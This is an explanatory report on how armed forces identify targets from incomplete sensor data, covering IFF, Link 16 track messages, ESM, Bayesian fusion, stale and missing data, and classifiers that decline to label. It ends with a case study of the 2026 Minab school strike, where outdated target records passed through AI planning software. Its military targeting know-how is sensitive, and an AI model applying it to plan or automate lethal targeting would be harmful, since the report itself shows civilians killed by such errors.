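# Identifying Targets from Partial Data: Sensor Fusion, Confidence and When a Military Classifier Should Refuse to Decide

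## What combat identification is and where a classifier fits

Combat identification means determining what a detected object is, and whose it is, well enough to decide whether to use force against it. Armed forces do this with radar, radio, cameras, intelligence reports and their own eyes, and partly with software that proposes an answer. They often don't have enough data to settle the question.

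Suppose a warship's radar shows an object 40 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots, which gives the crew about five minutes before it arrives. The ship has sent a coded challenge that friendly military aircraft answer automatically, and has received no answer. That proves little, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't answer either, nor would any aircraft that never carried the equipment. The crew also has an hour-old intelligence report of a hostile aircraft leaving an airfield on the coast. At 480 knots, that aircraft could now be anywhere within 480 nautical miles of the runway, and nothing in the report links it to the radar contact. The officer in charge still wants an identity for the object entered on the display.

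Combat identification is the established military term for this subject. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a handbook that the US armed services share, uses the term. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) quotes the joint definition, under which combat identification means characterising detected objects accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". Data that bears on whether a detected object is hostile could be called "enemy identifying information", but that phrase does not appear to be an established term of military doctrine. Engineers have their own terms for the data. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, writes of identification evidence, while Ristic and Smets write of identity declarations.

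The definition sets no required degree of certainty. The accuracy needed depends on the decision, and Farrell places the standard outside the identification process, in the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when forces may open or continue fire. The same evidence about an object can therefore be sufficient under some orders but not others.

### From detection to decision

From detection, the ship's crew learns only that something reflects radar energy at a certain range and bearing. After a few sweeps, the combat system joins echoes that plausibly come from one object into a track, a running record of position and motion. The crew or the software adds later information to this record. This is convenient, but tracks can be confused with one another. Farrell describes an adversary's track that becomes indistinguishable from a civilian's after the identifying evidence has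 come in. An operator who missed the mix-up would apply sound evidence to the wrong object.

Classification narrows down what kind of object the track represents. A speed of 480 knots rules out ships and helicopters, and height, size of echo and radio emissions may narrow the possibilities further. Link 16, the encrypted data network over which NATO and allied forces share tracks, classifies them at three levels: a broad category such as air or surface, then a platform such as fighter or destroyer, then a specific model such as the F-16. A classification doesn't have to reach the most specific level. Farrell proposes reporting the broader class when the evidence fits several narrow ones, provided the loss of detail is not too great, because a hurried operator can use "fighter" more readily than a list of candidate models with a number beside each.

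Identity is the allegiance that the crew or the system assigns to a track. Its values in NATO standards include friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile and unknown. Some of the evidence for identity differs from the evidence for type. The U.S. Air Force considers electronic means, such as the coded challenge, the fastest and most reliable. It considers visual means, and procedural ones such as checking whether an aircraft keeps to an agreed route, less practical but sometimes necessary.

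Before the crew can use force, someone still has to judge how urgent the threat is, choose a response, check it against the rules of engagement and give the order. Hammond's *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* treats the first of these steps as a separate modelling problem. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides the sequence into 28 functions, from first detection to the assessment of an attack's effects. "Classify" and "identify" are numbers 6 and 7, while "verify rules of engagement" and "issue order" are numbers 21 and 22. The gap between 7 and 22 gives a fair idea of how much remains to be decided after a contact is labelled, although the functions are not in strict chronological order. They overlap and recur, and the list even places the creation of a track after classification.

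### Type, identity and lawful target

The verb "identify" covers three questions that people easily confuse: what kind of object something is, whose side it is on, and whether attacking it is lawful.

A target's type is a hint about its identity. Ristic and Smets give an example of a rule connecting the two: if the target is a Boeing 737, then it is neutral or friendly with probability 0.8. The rule does not divide the 0.8 between neutral and friendly, and it leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned rather than giving it to "hostile". The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified 737, so an opponent of the United States who assumed every 737 was an airliner would sometimes misidentify a warplane.

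Doctrine and engineering define combat identification differently. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels: whether a target is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and an attempt to determine its intent. Farrell treats combat identification as estimating an object's type, although the article's examples concern adversaries and civilians. Two combat identification systems can therefore be designed to determine different things, and a claim that one is 95 per cent accurate is unclear unless it specifies what the system identifies.

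Whether an attack is lawful is a separate question from any of the Air Force's levels. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on members of the enemy's armed forces until they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight, and it forbids attacks on civilians. A crew may correctly identify a vessel as an enemy patrol boat and still have no right to fire because the sailors aboard have surrendered. The lawfulness of an attack also depends on the target's surroundings. Voss's *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict) describes a case in which intercepted emissions indicate a weapon system's radar, so analysts collect imagery, which reveals a large civilian apartment complex nearby. Even if the radar is correctly identified, whether an attack on it would be lawful depends partly on the people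 in the apartments, and a label identifying the radar includes no information about them.

### Where the classifier sits

In this report, a classifier is a procedure that takes measurements of an object and returns one label from a fixed list. It is often a program trained on examples with known labels. It can label an object's type, identity or both. It cannot settle the legal question from the same measurements, because the answer also depends on what surrounds the object, the orders in force and what has happened since the last observation.

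Johnson and colleagues scored eight artificial intelligence methods to work out which suited each of their 28 functions. They used four criteria: the kind of output the function needs, the kind of learning the available data allows, how far a user must be able to follow the reasoning, and the number of input variables. Logistic regression and association rules scored highest for both "classify" and "identify". Logistic regression turns measurements into a probability for each class, while association rules are if-then statements that a program extracts from data. The scores are the team's judgements, not results of trials on sensor data. The scoring also did not consider uncertainty or whether a method can withhold an answer, although the team writes elsewhere in the paper that people who rely on such systems need to understand how uncertain a recommendation is.

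The same table matches association rules to "verify rules of engagement" and to "issue order". Johnson and colleagues say that they aim to support decision-makers, not necessarily replace them, and that functions with more at stake often require a human. Still, the table shows how easily a list of functions obscures the difference between identifying an object and ordering an attack on it.

That difference depends on what happens to the label once the classifier has produced it. In a decision aid, the label goes to a person. If the screen on the ship shows "suspect", the officer can wait for another sweep, call the aircraft by radio, or ask a neighbouring ship what it has. In a weapon system that acts on labels, the label itself triggers the next step, and the designers must settle in advance what the system does when no label is available. It might hold fire. It might also fire on anything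 that has failed to show itself a friend, and then a broken transponder is enough to bring on an attack. A refusal to classify is therefore only as safe as the default behind it. (A decision aid has a milder form of the same trouble, since a person with five minutes and a dozen tracks may confirm whatever the screen proposes.)

Poor identification can keep the decision to fire at a higher level of command. The U.S. Air Force allows the commander responsible for air defence to delegate the authority to engage to a control and reporting centre, a radar and control facility below the main air headquarters. Where the means of identification are limited, that centre may be the lowest tactical level to hold the authority.

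### When every label is a poor one

An example with invented numbers shows how new evidence changes the probability that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft have flown this approach to the ship's position and 50 of them were hostile. The prior, which is the probability before the new observation, is then 5 per cent. The object on the radar now turns towards the ship and descends. Of hostile aircraft, 80 per cent do this, and so do 10 per cent of the others, perhaps because there is an airport beyond the ship. These two figures are likelihoods: each is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true. Among the 1,000 aircraft, 40 hostile and 95 harmless ones would make the manoeuvre, so the probability that this one is hostile is 40 in 135, or about 30 per cent. This is the posterior, the probability after the observation. A crew member who remembered only that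 80 per cent of hostile aircraft behave like this would badly overestimate the danger.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 30 per cent of the objects to which it gives a 30 per cent chance of being hostile should turn out to be hostile. Calibration can be judged only over many cases, because a single outcome is consistent with both a calibrated system and a poorly calibrated one.

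An ordinary classifier with only two labels to choose from would return "not hostile" here, because that label leads by 70 per cent to 30. The calculation is correct and the 30 per cent may be perfectly calibrated, but the label omits what the crew most needs to know, which is that three in ten aircraft given this label on this evidence are hostile. Firing would be worse than acting on the label, since seven in ten are not hostile. The sensible reading is that the evidence does not yet support action on either label, but the classifier cannot output that unless its designers have given it a way to do so.

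A classifier can also fail because the true answer is missing from its list. Suppose the list contains only fighters, airliners and helicopters, and the object is a drone. Its echo has a pattern that turns up in one fighter in 1,000, one airliner in 5,000 and one helicopter in 20,000. If the three classes were equally common beforehand, the posterior for "fighter" is 80 per cent. The echo is rare for all three classes, and "fighter" gets a high posterior only because the other two fit even worse. Farrell makes this objection to the two standard ways of combining evidence, Bayesian inference (the method of the last example) and Dempster–Shafer theory, a related method that can give weight to sets of hypotheses. Both rescale their results so that the listed hypotheses share all the belief, even if none of them fits the evidence well. The objection applies only to a closed list. A designer can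 add an entry called "other", but must then say how probable each observation would be for an object that nobody has described, and there is no good data for that.

Operators have long been able to label a track "unknown" in these situations, but using the label freely has drawbacks. The U.S. Air Force values timely identification because it lets crews engage enemy aircraft and missiles beyond visual range and lowers the risk to friendly forces. It also warns that over-restrictive rules of engagement can leave airmen waiting for approval when they should act. A classifier that labeled every track "unknown" would be useless to the ship, even though it would never mislabel an airliner.

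So the user needs to know when no label is warranted, and preferably why. If an object is 30 per cent likely to be hostile, the user needs more of the usual evidence, but if it matches nothing on the list, a person needs to look at what the list leaves out. Voss gives an example from intelligence work in which an analyst with a blurry image requests electronic intelligence from the same coordinates, to compare with known military radars. The analyst has made progress without naming the object. Similarly, the officer on the ship, who has five minutes, might radio the aircraft, provided the display shows that its identity is still open.

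## The data that identifies a target, and what Link 16 carries

An officer trying to identify a track has about ten sources of data. Some depend on the object's cooperation, as when an aircraft answers a challenge or broadcasts its name. Sensors provide more data by measuring what the object emits or reflects, with or without its cooperation. Context also helps, such as the object's route or a file on a ship of the same name. Most of this data shows that an object is a friend, or what type it is. Very little shows directly that it is hostile, so operators often reach that conclusion by eliminating other explanations.

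### Replies and broadcasts

The warship's coded challenge is part of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In the encrypted military modes, a valid reply shows that the aircraft's transponder holds a current key, which normally only friendly forces have. Despite the name, the exchange cannot identify a foe. A harmless aircraft may fail to reply because it has no transponder, or because its transponder is broken or holds an expired key. Silence still lowers the probability that the aircraft is friendly, by an amount that depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Procedures can also be weak. A senior US military council issued the order that led to Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), and also told the services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted mode then in use.

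Friendly units also report themselves without waiting for a challenge. On Link 16, a unit sends its position and identity over the encrypted network in a message called PPLI (Precise Participant Location and Identification), which can also include its fuel, weapons and current task. Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US manual that uses the older American name for Link 16, counts this among the link's most important benefits because frequent self-reports can reduce friendly fire. But a receiver gets these reports only from units that have a working terminal, have joined the network and are in radio reach of the receiver or a relay. Carrying the equipment doesn't guarantee safety either. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, although F/A-18s carry both IFF and Link 16.

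Most civilian airliners also broadcast their identity and position through ADS-B, a system built for air traffic control. Large ships use AIS, the Automatic Identification System, to avoid collisions. An AIS broadcast includes the ship's name, type, position, course and destination, and an identity number whose country code shows where the ship is registered. Both systems are useful for identifying ordinary traffic, but neither authenticates the sender, so a broadcast proves only that someone is transmitting those details.

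*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how a command system that Airbus built for naval and ground forces uses AIS as evidence of a ship's allegiance and of whether it is civilian or military. If it can, the system looks the ship up in an intelligence database that lists its allegiance, sensors and weapons. Warships usually don't have that database on board, in which case the system checks the ship's country code against a list of friendly, neutral and hostile countries. To separate civilian from military ships it consults a second list, and if the ship isn't there, it has only the ship's own claim, the "type of ship" in the broadcast. Country of registration is also a poor guide to allegiance, since many owners register their ships in countries with which they have no other connection.

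Bodenmüller's system compares the AIS broadcast with other records and alerts the operator to large discrepancies. The operator can then discard the AIS data or mark the vessel as a suspected spoofer. A missing AIS signal is even less informative than a dubious one. The system's probability table has one entry for both ships without a transponder and ships that have switched theirs off, so a fishing boat that never had a transponder and a warship that has turned its transponder off produce the same evidence.

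### Emissions, echoes and pictures

An object that reports nothing may still reveal itself by using its radar or radio. Receivers called electronic support measures (ESM) pick up these signals and measure properties such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Software compares the measurements with a library of known emitters, then works out which aircraft or ships carry the matching emitter. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (Taghavi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes ESM output that can range from raw measurements to a finished "threat category".

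The step from emitter to owner is weak because manufacturers sell the same radar to several navies and to merchant fleets. If only one adversary uses a certain radar, an intercept is close to direct evidence of hostility, provided the emitter library is right. A fire-control radar trained on one's own ship is also evidence of intent, which few other measurements provide. A crew that keeps its transmitters off provides none of this evidence. Taghavi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated sea with a single ship, so their results show little about how it would perform near a coast where dozens of vessels transmit at once.

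Radar echoes can help identify an aircraft's type. Methods that armed forces call non-cooperative target recognition compare features of the echo with those of known aircraft, without needing a reply from the target. A match can establish that the object is, say, an Su-27, but not whose it is, since both Russia and Ukraine fly them.

Airborne radar that detects moving vehicles classifies them more coarsely. The NATO format for its reports uses categories such as "wheeled vehicle", "helicopter" and "maritime", with an optional probability. Bodenmüller advises engineers to ask the manufacturer what the categories and probabilities mean, and to adjust their system to each radar. Probabilities from different suppliers' radars are not necessarily comparable, even when they appear in the same standard field.

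Images can be the most informative source. A good one may show a weapon, a national marking or people surrendering. Bodenmüller's system feeds images from daylight and infrared cameras into recognition software, which returns a probability for each category of platform. Those probabilities cover only the type of platform, so someone still has to look for details such as markings or signs of surrender. The larger problem is getting an image at all, or getting it in time. Farrell gives imagery as the typical example of evidence that is highly informative but sparse or late.

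### Movement, routes and records

Every radar track includes movement. Speed rules out many identities, since no airliner flies at Mach 2, but the remaining candidates are hard to tell apart by speed, height and heading. Zhao (2019), in *Demonstrating a Tactical Server Concept Leveraging Big Data, Deep Analytics, Machine Learning*, trained six methods on 1.3 million aircraft tracks from four days of ADS-B data, using 15 features such as average speed and total change of heading. Zhao then tested how well they picked out commercial flights among 340,000 tracks from a fifth day.

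Each method scored the tracks, and Zhao compared the half that looked most commercial with the other half. With a neural network, 99.4 per cent of the first half and 96.6 per cent of the second were commercial. The first half therefore contained about 950 non-commercial flights and the second about 5,800, a sixfold difference that shows movement does help to distinguish them. But 29 out of 30 tracks in the second half were still commercial, and a program that called every track commercial would have been right 98 per cent of the time. Zhao concludes that the demonstration shows the approach to be feasible. That is fair for the ranking, but every aircraft in the data was broadcasting its position, and classifying an aircraft as non-commercial falls far short of showing that it is hostile.

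Air forces also compare an aircraft's movement with planned routes. Keeping to a published route at the expected height and time suggests that an aircraft is a friend or civilian. A hostile pilot can fly the same route, so this evidence counts only to the extent that the enemy doesn't know the route or would find it hard to follow. Aircraft also leave their routes for many harmless reasons, such as storms, engine trouble and navigation errors.

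Intelligence records can link an object to a side, which most sensors can't do. A report that a squadron has moved to an airfield, or that a named tanker carries arms, may be direct evidence about hostility, but someone still has to connect the squadron or tanker with a blip. An unbroken track is the best way to do that. If radar has followed an aircraft since it left an enemy runway, the crew knows its origin without needing its type. Farrell therefore wants a system that recovers a lost track to restore the track's history as well, including its point of origin. If the system joins the wrong two tracks, it will attach one object's history to another.

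Evidence that a contact is friendly is easier to get than evidence that it is hostile, because friends carry equipment to identify themselves to their own side, while an enemy has no reason to transmit proof of being one. Only a few things directly support "hostile": an attack under way, a fire-control radar trained on one's own ship, an emitter only the enemy uses, a track from an enemy base, or a good picture. Without any of these, the crew reasons by elimination. This works only if every friend and civilian in the area reliably shows up in some other source, and a single failed transponder breaks that condition.

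### What a Link 16 track contains

Most crews see only a few of these sources directly and receive the rest through the network. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guide for operators, describes Link 16 as a radio system in which units take turns transmitting. Each second has 128 time slots, and a unit transmits in the slots that planners have assigned to it. Units send most tactical data in fixed-format messages, in which each field has a set number of bits and each pattern of bits has a set meaning.

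Two types of message produce the symbols on an operator's display. A PPLI comes from the unit it describes. A surveillance track comes from another unit that has detected the object, usually with radar or IFF, but sometimes with infrared cameras or intercepted signals. This difference matters more than the display may suggest. A PPLI that reports "friend" amounts to an encrypted signature, whereas a surveillance track marked "friend" is another unit's judgement. An indirect PPLI falls between the two. Units on older links cannot transmit on Link 16, so another unit forwards their position and identity.

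Air Land Sea Application Center gives an example of how the link identifies a track:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Environment | Air |
| Identity | Friend |
| Platform | Fighter |
| Activity | Combat air patrol |
| Specific type | FA-18 |
| Nationality | Canada |

Link 16 has three levels of type, shown in the first, third and fifth rows. Identity has a separate row, so a unit can report a hostile object of unknown type, or an F-16 of unknown allegiance. None of the six rows records how the sender reached its answer.

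Bodenmüller's system chooses among the six standard identities. Link 16 introduced two of them, "neutral" for tracks and "suspect" in place of the older Link 11's "unknown assumed enemy". The old phrase was clumsy, but it made clear that nobody had identified the object and that the crew was only assuming it was an enemy. "Suspect" fits better on a screen, but a reader who doesn't know its history could easily take it to mean that somebody has found evidence against the object.

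The choice among the six values also depends on the consequences of a mistake, so they are not steps on a scale of probability. Bodenmüller's system calculates probabilities, then picks the label with the lowest expected loss, using a table of how bad each mistake would be. Operators can switch to a different table when the alert state rises from peace to tension, or when an object enters the ship's self-defence zone. Two ships with identical evidence may therefore transmit different labels while both follow their instructions.

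A Link 16 track carries a track quality number from 0 to 15, which describes how accurate the track's position is. The top value requires accuracy better than 50 feet, and zero marks a non-real-time track entered by a unit without integrated sensors. An operator might mistake this number for confidence in the identification, but a "hostile" track of quality 15 could still be an airliner.

### Sending conclusions or sending evidence

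A ship's crew that receives "hostile" over the link cannot tell whether the label rests on an intercepted fire-control radar, an unanswered IFF challenge or an operator's hunch. This is Bodenmüller's main objection to exchanging final identities. When forces with different systems work together, their judgements are also often not comparable.

His alternative is to transmit one step earlier. Each source makes a declaration, such as "this is radar type X". A table prepared in advance lists how probable that declaration would be for each type of object the source can distinguish: perhaps 0.9 if the radar really is type X, 0.1 if it is the similar type Y, and 0.01 for anything else. The sender would transmit this row of probabilities, which are called likelihoods. They show how well the source can tell X from Y. Each receiver then works out allegiance from its own records of who operates the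 radar and its own estimate of what is flying in the area.

An example with invented numbers shows what the receiver gains from the likelihoods. Suppose that, given both ships' records, the declaration is nine times as probable for a hostile aircraft as for any other. The first ship's settings assume that 30 per cent of aircraft in the area are hostile, so it calculates a probability of 79 per cent and transmits "hostile". The second ship has a newer estimate of 2 per cent, made after civilian flights resumed. With the likelihoods, it can use that estimate to calculate a probability of 16 per cent from the same evidence. If it receives only the label, it has to accept or reject the first ship's outdated assumption without seeing it.

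Link 16 can also carry some of the evidence behind an identity label. Northrop Grumman's list of messages includes one for IFF information about a track, one for measurements of intercepted signals, one for images and one that lets units report that they disagree about an identity. But the evidence travels separately from the label, and someone has to request it or fit it together, perhaps with only five minutes to do so. Displays offer a simpler remedy. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US standard for track symbols, puts the letter N inside the symbol when a non-cooperative recognition device made the identification. The letter doesn't show how reliable the device is, but an operator who sees it knows that no person has seen the aircraft and no transponder has answered.

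Exchanging likelihoods requires every participant to have compatible tables. Space is also limited, since a standard Link 16 time slot holds only three 70-bit words, but Bodenmüller suggests that units can agree on a set of likelihood rows beforehand and transmit a reference to one of them. Eight bits would be enough to select from 256 rows. Secrecy looks like the harder obstacle, because a table of how often a sensor confuses X with Y reveals its weaknesses, and allies may not want to share that.

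Outsiders are also limited in what they can conclude about the proposal, because Bodenmüller publishes no significant test results, which he says would disclose restricted information. The argument for sending evidence therefore rests more on logic than on measured performance. He reports that identifications from the systems in service met operators' expectations. This is somewhat reassuring, but operators can make the same mistakes as a system, so a comparison with the objects' true identities would be much stronger evidence.

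### Counting one observation twice

A second problem arises when labels don't show where they came from. Suppose a frigate intercepts a radar signal from an unidentified aircraft and reports the track as "suspect". A patrol aircraft has the same object on radar but no evidence about its identity, so its crew adopts the frigate's label. Later the patrol aircraft has the better view of the object and takes over reporting the track. The frigate's crew now receives "suspect" from the patrol aircraft and takes it as confirmation, although the label is based only on the frigate's own observation.

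Suppose that 5 per cent of aircraft in the area are hostile, and that the intercepted signal is again nine times as probable for a hostile aircraft as for any other. The correct posterior is 32 per cent. If the frigate's software treats the returned label as a second, independent observation of equal weight, it calculates 81 per cent. Another trip round the network raises this to 97 per cent, although no sensor has measured anything since the first intercept.

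Link 16 has a message for a related problem that operators call dual designation, where one object has two tracks. A unit uses the message to name the track to keep and the one to drop. This tidies the display but doesn't remove the repeated evidence from an identity already computed from both tracks.

Sending likelihoods would not by itself prevent double counting. Bodenmüller's system multiplies the likelihoods from its own sensors and from other units, and he does not discuss what happens if the same row of likelihoods arrives by two routes. Multiplication is correct only if the observations are independent given the object's true class. Taghavi and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine overlapping reports from several ESM receivers. Tagging each observation with its sensor and time would let a receiver recognise and ignore duplicates. This is much easier with a report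 of an observation than with a label that may be based on several observations.

Noting where a report came from still leaves one form of repetition undetected. Two ships may intercept the same radar with separate receivers, at different times, and look it up in copies of the same library. If the library assigns that radar to the wrong aircraft, both ships will make the same mistake, and their agreement adds almost no evidence about who is flying the aircraft.

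When the patrol aircraft returns the label "suspect", the right figure is 81 per cent if it had an independent source as good as the frigate's, but 32 per cent if it merely repeated the frigate's label. The label doesn't show which happened, so the frigate's crew has to ask the aircraft's crew what they saw.

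## Ways in which data is partial: missing, late, ambiguous, conflicting or out of date

A crew's data about a contact can fall short in several ways, and the remedy for one is often useless for another. Farrell names four challenges in combining such evidence: uncertainty, ambiguity, conflict and an incomplete list of hypotheses. Old data is a fifth, and by most accounts it led US forces to strike a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026.

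### Kinds of partial data

Data is missing when a source that could have reported did not. Suppose a destroyer is following a ship by radar, and the patrol aircraft that would normally photograph the ship is on the ground for repairs. The destroyer's crew has no photograph and must find another source or wait.

Sometimes the source provides only vague data. The aircraft photographs the ship through haze, and the ship could be a corvette or a coastguard cutter. Farrell calls this "uncertainty", using the word narrowly to mean imprecise evidence about an object.

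A late report may be precise but still hard to match to a current track. Suppose the aircraft photographs a missile boat at 10:00, but the picture reaches the destroyer at 10:40. At 18 knots the boat has covered 12 nautical miles, and the radar now shows four tracks within that distance of the place in the photograph. Farrell's method searches the stored tracks for one that passed the place at 10:00 and attaches the photograph to that point in the track. It then checks whether the track was confused with another between 10:00 and the present. A system that keeps only current positions can't do this, so its operator has to guess or discard the picture.

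Evidence is ambiguous, in Farrell's sense, when it may belong to more than one object. The destroyer intercepts a fire-control radar on a bearing of 040 degrees, and two ships lie on that bearing, one behind the other. The crew has strong evidence of a warship but doesn't know which of the two it is. The same problem arises when two tracks cross and nobody can tell afterwards which is which.

Sources conflict when they can't all be right about one object, as when a ship's AIS broadcast describes a tanker but a photograph shows a missile launcher. One source may be wrong, but Farrell points out that ambiguity can also produce conflict. The broadcast may come from a tanker, and the photograph may show a missile boat beside it. The crew should rule this out before choosing which source to believe.

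Out-of-date data was once true but no longer is. For example, a file may list a trawler as belonging to an enemy's intelligence service, although the service sold it to a fishing company two years ago. A crew that checked for all the problems above could miss the error, because the file is precise, concerns the right ship and may not conflict with any other data on board.

The target's true type may also be missing from the system's list, as it was for the drone whose echo suggested a fighter. A merchant ship that launches armed drones poses the same problem, because it doesn't fit neatly under "merchant" or "warship".

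### What silence can show

A missing report is sometimes evidence in itself, and an unanswered IFF challenge shows how much the weight of that evidence can vary.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 aircraft on an approach are friendly, and the other 100, airliners as well as enemies, can't answer the encrypted military challenge. If friendly aircraft fail to answer one time in 50, 18 of them are silent along with the other 100, so a silent aircraft has a 15 per cent chance of being friendly. If jamming blocks half the replies, 450 friendly aircraft are silent and the chance rises to 82 per cent. If the ship's own transmitter is broken and sends no challenge, all 1,000 aircraft are silent and the chance is 90 per cent, the same as for any aircraft on the approach.

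An operator who sees only "no reply" can't tell why none came, so the system has to record whether the ship sent a challenge and whether anything could have blocked the answer.

A change from reporting to silence can be more telling than silence alone. A ship that has broadcast on AIS for three days and stops broadcasting near a blockaded port deserves more suspicion than a fishing boat that never had a transmitter, although the ship's equipment may have failed. If the ship went silent to hide its position, statisticians would call the data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the missing value.

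A missing record in a database is often weak evidence that something is absent. If no analyst has searched a site for civilians, the file will not mention civilians whether they are there or not. A search that found nobody is much stronger evidence, so the file should record the search and when it took place.

### How filled gaps mislead

Many classifiers need a value in every field, so engineers often fill the empty ones with a typical value, which can be misleading. For example, if airliners cross the area at about 35,000 feet and helicopters at about 1,000, in equal numbers, a track of unknown height would get the average, 18,000 feet, which suits neither.

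Filling in missing data with the most common value has a worse effect. If 95 of every 100 aircraft in the training data were civilian, those values will mostly be typical of civilian aircraft, so a hostile aircraft will look more civilian the more of its data is missing. In a database of military targets, the bias is reversed, and a site with many blank fields will look more like a barracks.

The filled record also looks complete, so the next user has no reason to doubt it. It is safer to leave the field blank, store the reason, and give the classifier a separate input that marks the gap. A Bayesian calculation can leave out the missing observation, but doing so treats the silence as equally probable under every hypothesis. In the example of the 1,000 aircraft, the chance that an aircraft is friendly would stay at 90 per cent when the right figure might be 15.

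The last known value is probably the most common substitute for missing data. Operators need it, because a display that dropped a track's identity after every missed radar sweep would be useless. But without a date, they can't tell whether the value was observed years ago or this morning.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds while the school was in session. The most detailed account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

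US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building once stood inside the compound's perimeter. According to Military Times, Amnesty International analysed satellite images and dated the wall between the school and the compound to some time from 2013 to 2016. Bloomberg reviewed commercial images and found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

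At least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main database the military uses to develop its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Old entries were also a problem outside Iran. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

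The coordinates for the strike came from officers at US Central Command, who used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing the same newspaper, reports that the images targeting officials used were seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The military's images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising a school.

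Planners had little time to find out, because the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for planners and commanders. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why.

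Two human checks might have helped. In recent years the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had routinely reviewed proposed targets, but cuts had shrunk Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team looked at Minab. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

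Sources disagree about how many people the strike on the Minab school killed. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records the Iranian authorities' figure of 168, and the UN human rights chief cited "a reported 168" in a statement from OHCHR (2026). Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists these as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same total from Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed witnesses. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's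 figure seems the most reliable, because it is later than the 168 and accounts for each group of victims, but it comes from one side in the war.

### Official findings and press accounts

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. A preliminary inquiry found in March that the US was likely responsible, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November, while the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. The elections passed without an explanation, and on 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that relays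 an article in The Atlantic, said the causes of the strike had still not been stated and gave a toll of more than 170. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to release the report.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran announced on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the Minab school strike and that it was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. It judged the US failure to update its intelligence and verify the target to be reckless, which is worse than negligent. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman responded without addressing the evidence, saying that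 the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

Unlike Bloomberg, the mission found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In the press accounts, the site reached the target list through its old classification. If the mission is right, planners also had a newer report, which they failed to verify, and stale data explains only part of the error. The Pentagon's report could settle this.

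### People or software

Within days of the strike, critics blamed artificial intelligence. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human error instead. In their account, the compound was a fixed target on a list that people had compiled over decades. Human analysts overlooked changes in the images and public information about the school, or failed to add what they knew to the database. Even Iranian business listings included the school. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since it can compare images and search public records on a scale that people can't.

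According to the September reporting, too, the record was wrong before Maven received it, but staff also relied too heavily on the software afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, though they differ on where the blame lies. The later account deserves more weight on events inside Central Command because its sources took part in the inquiry, while some of Albergotti's described what reviewers would normally have done. But all the sources spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check either account against the documents.

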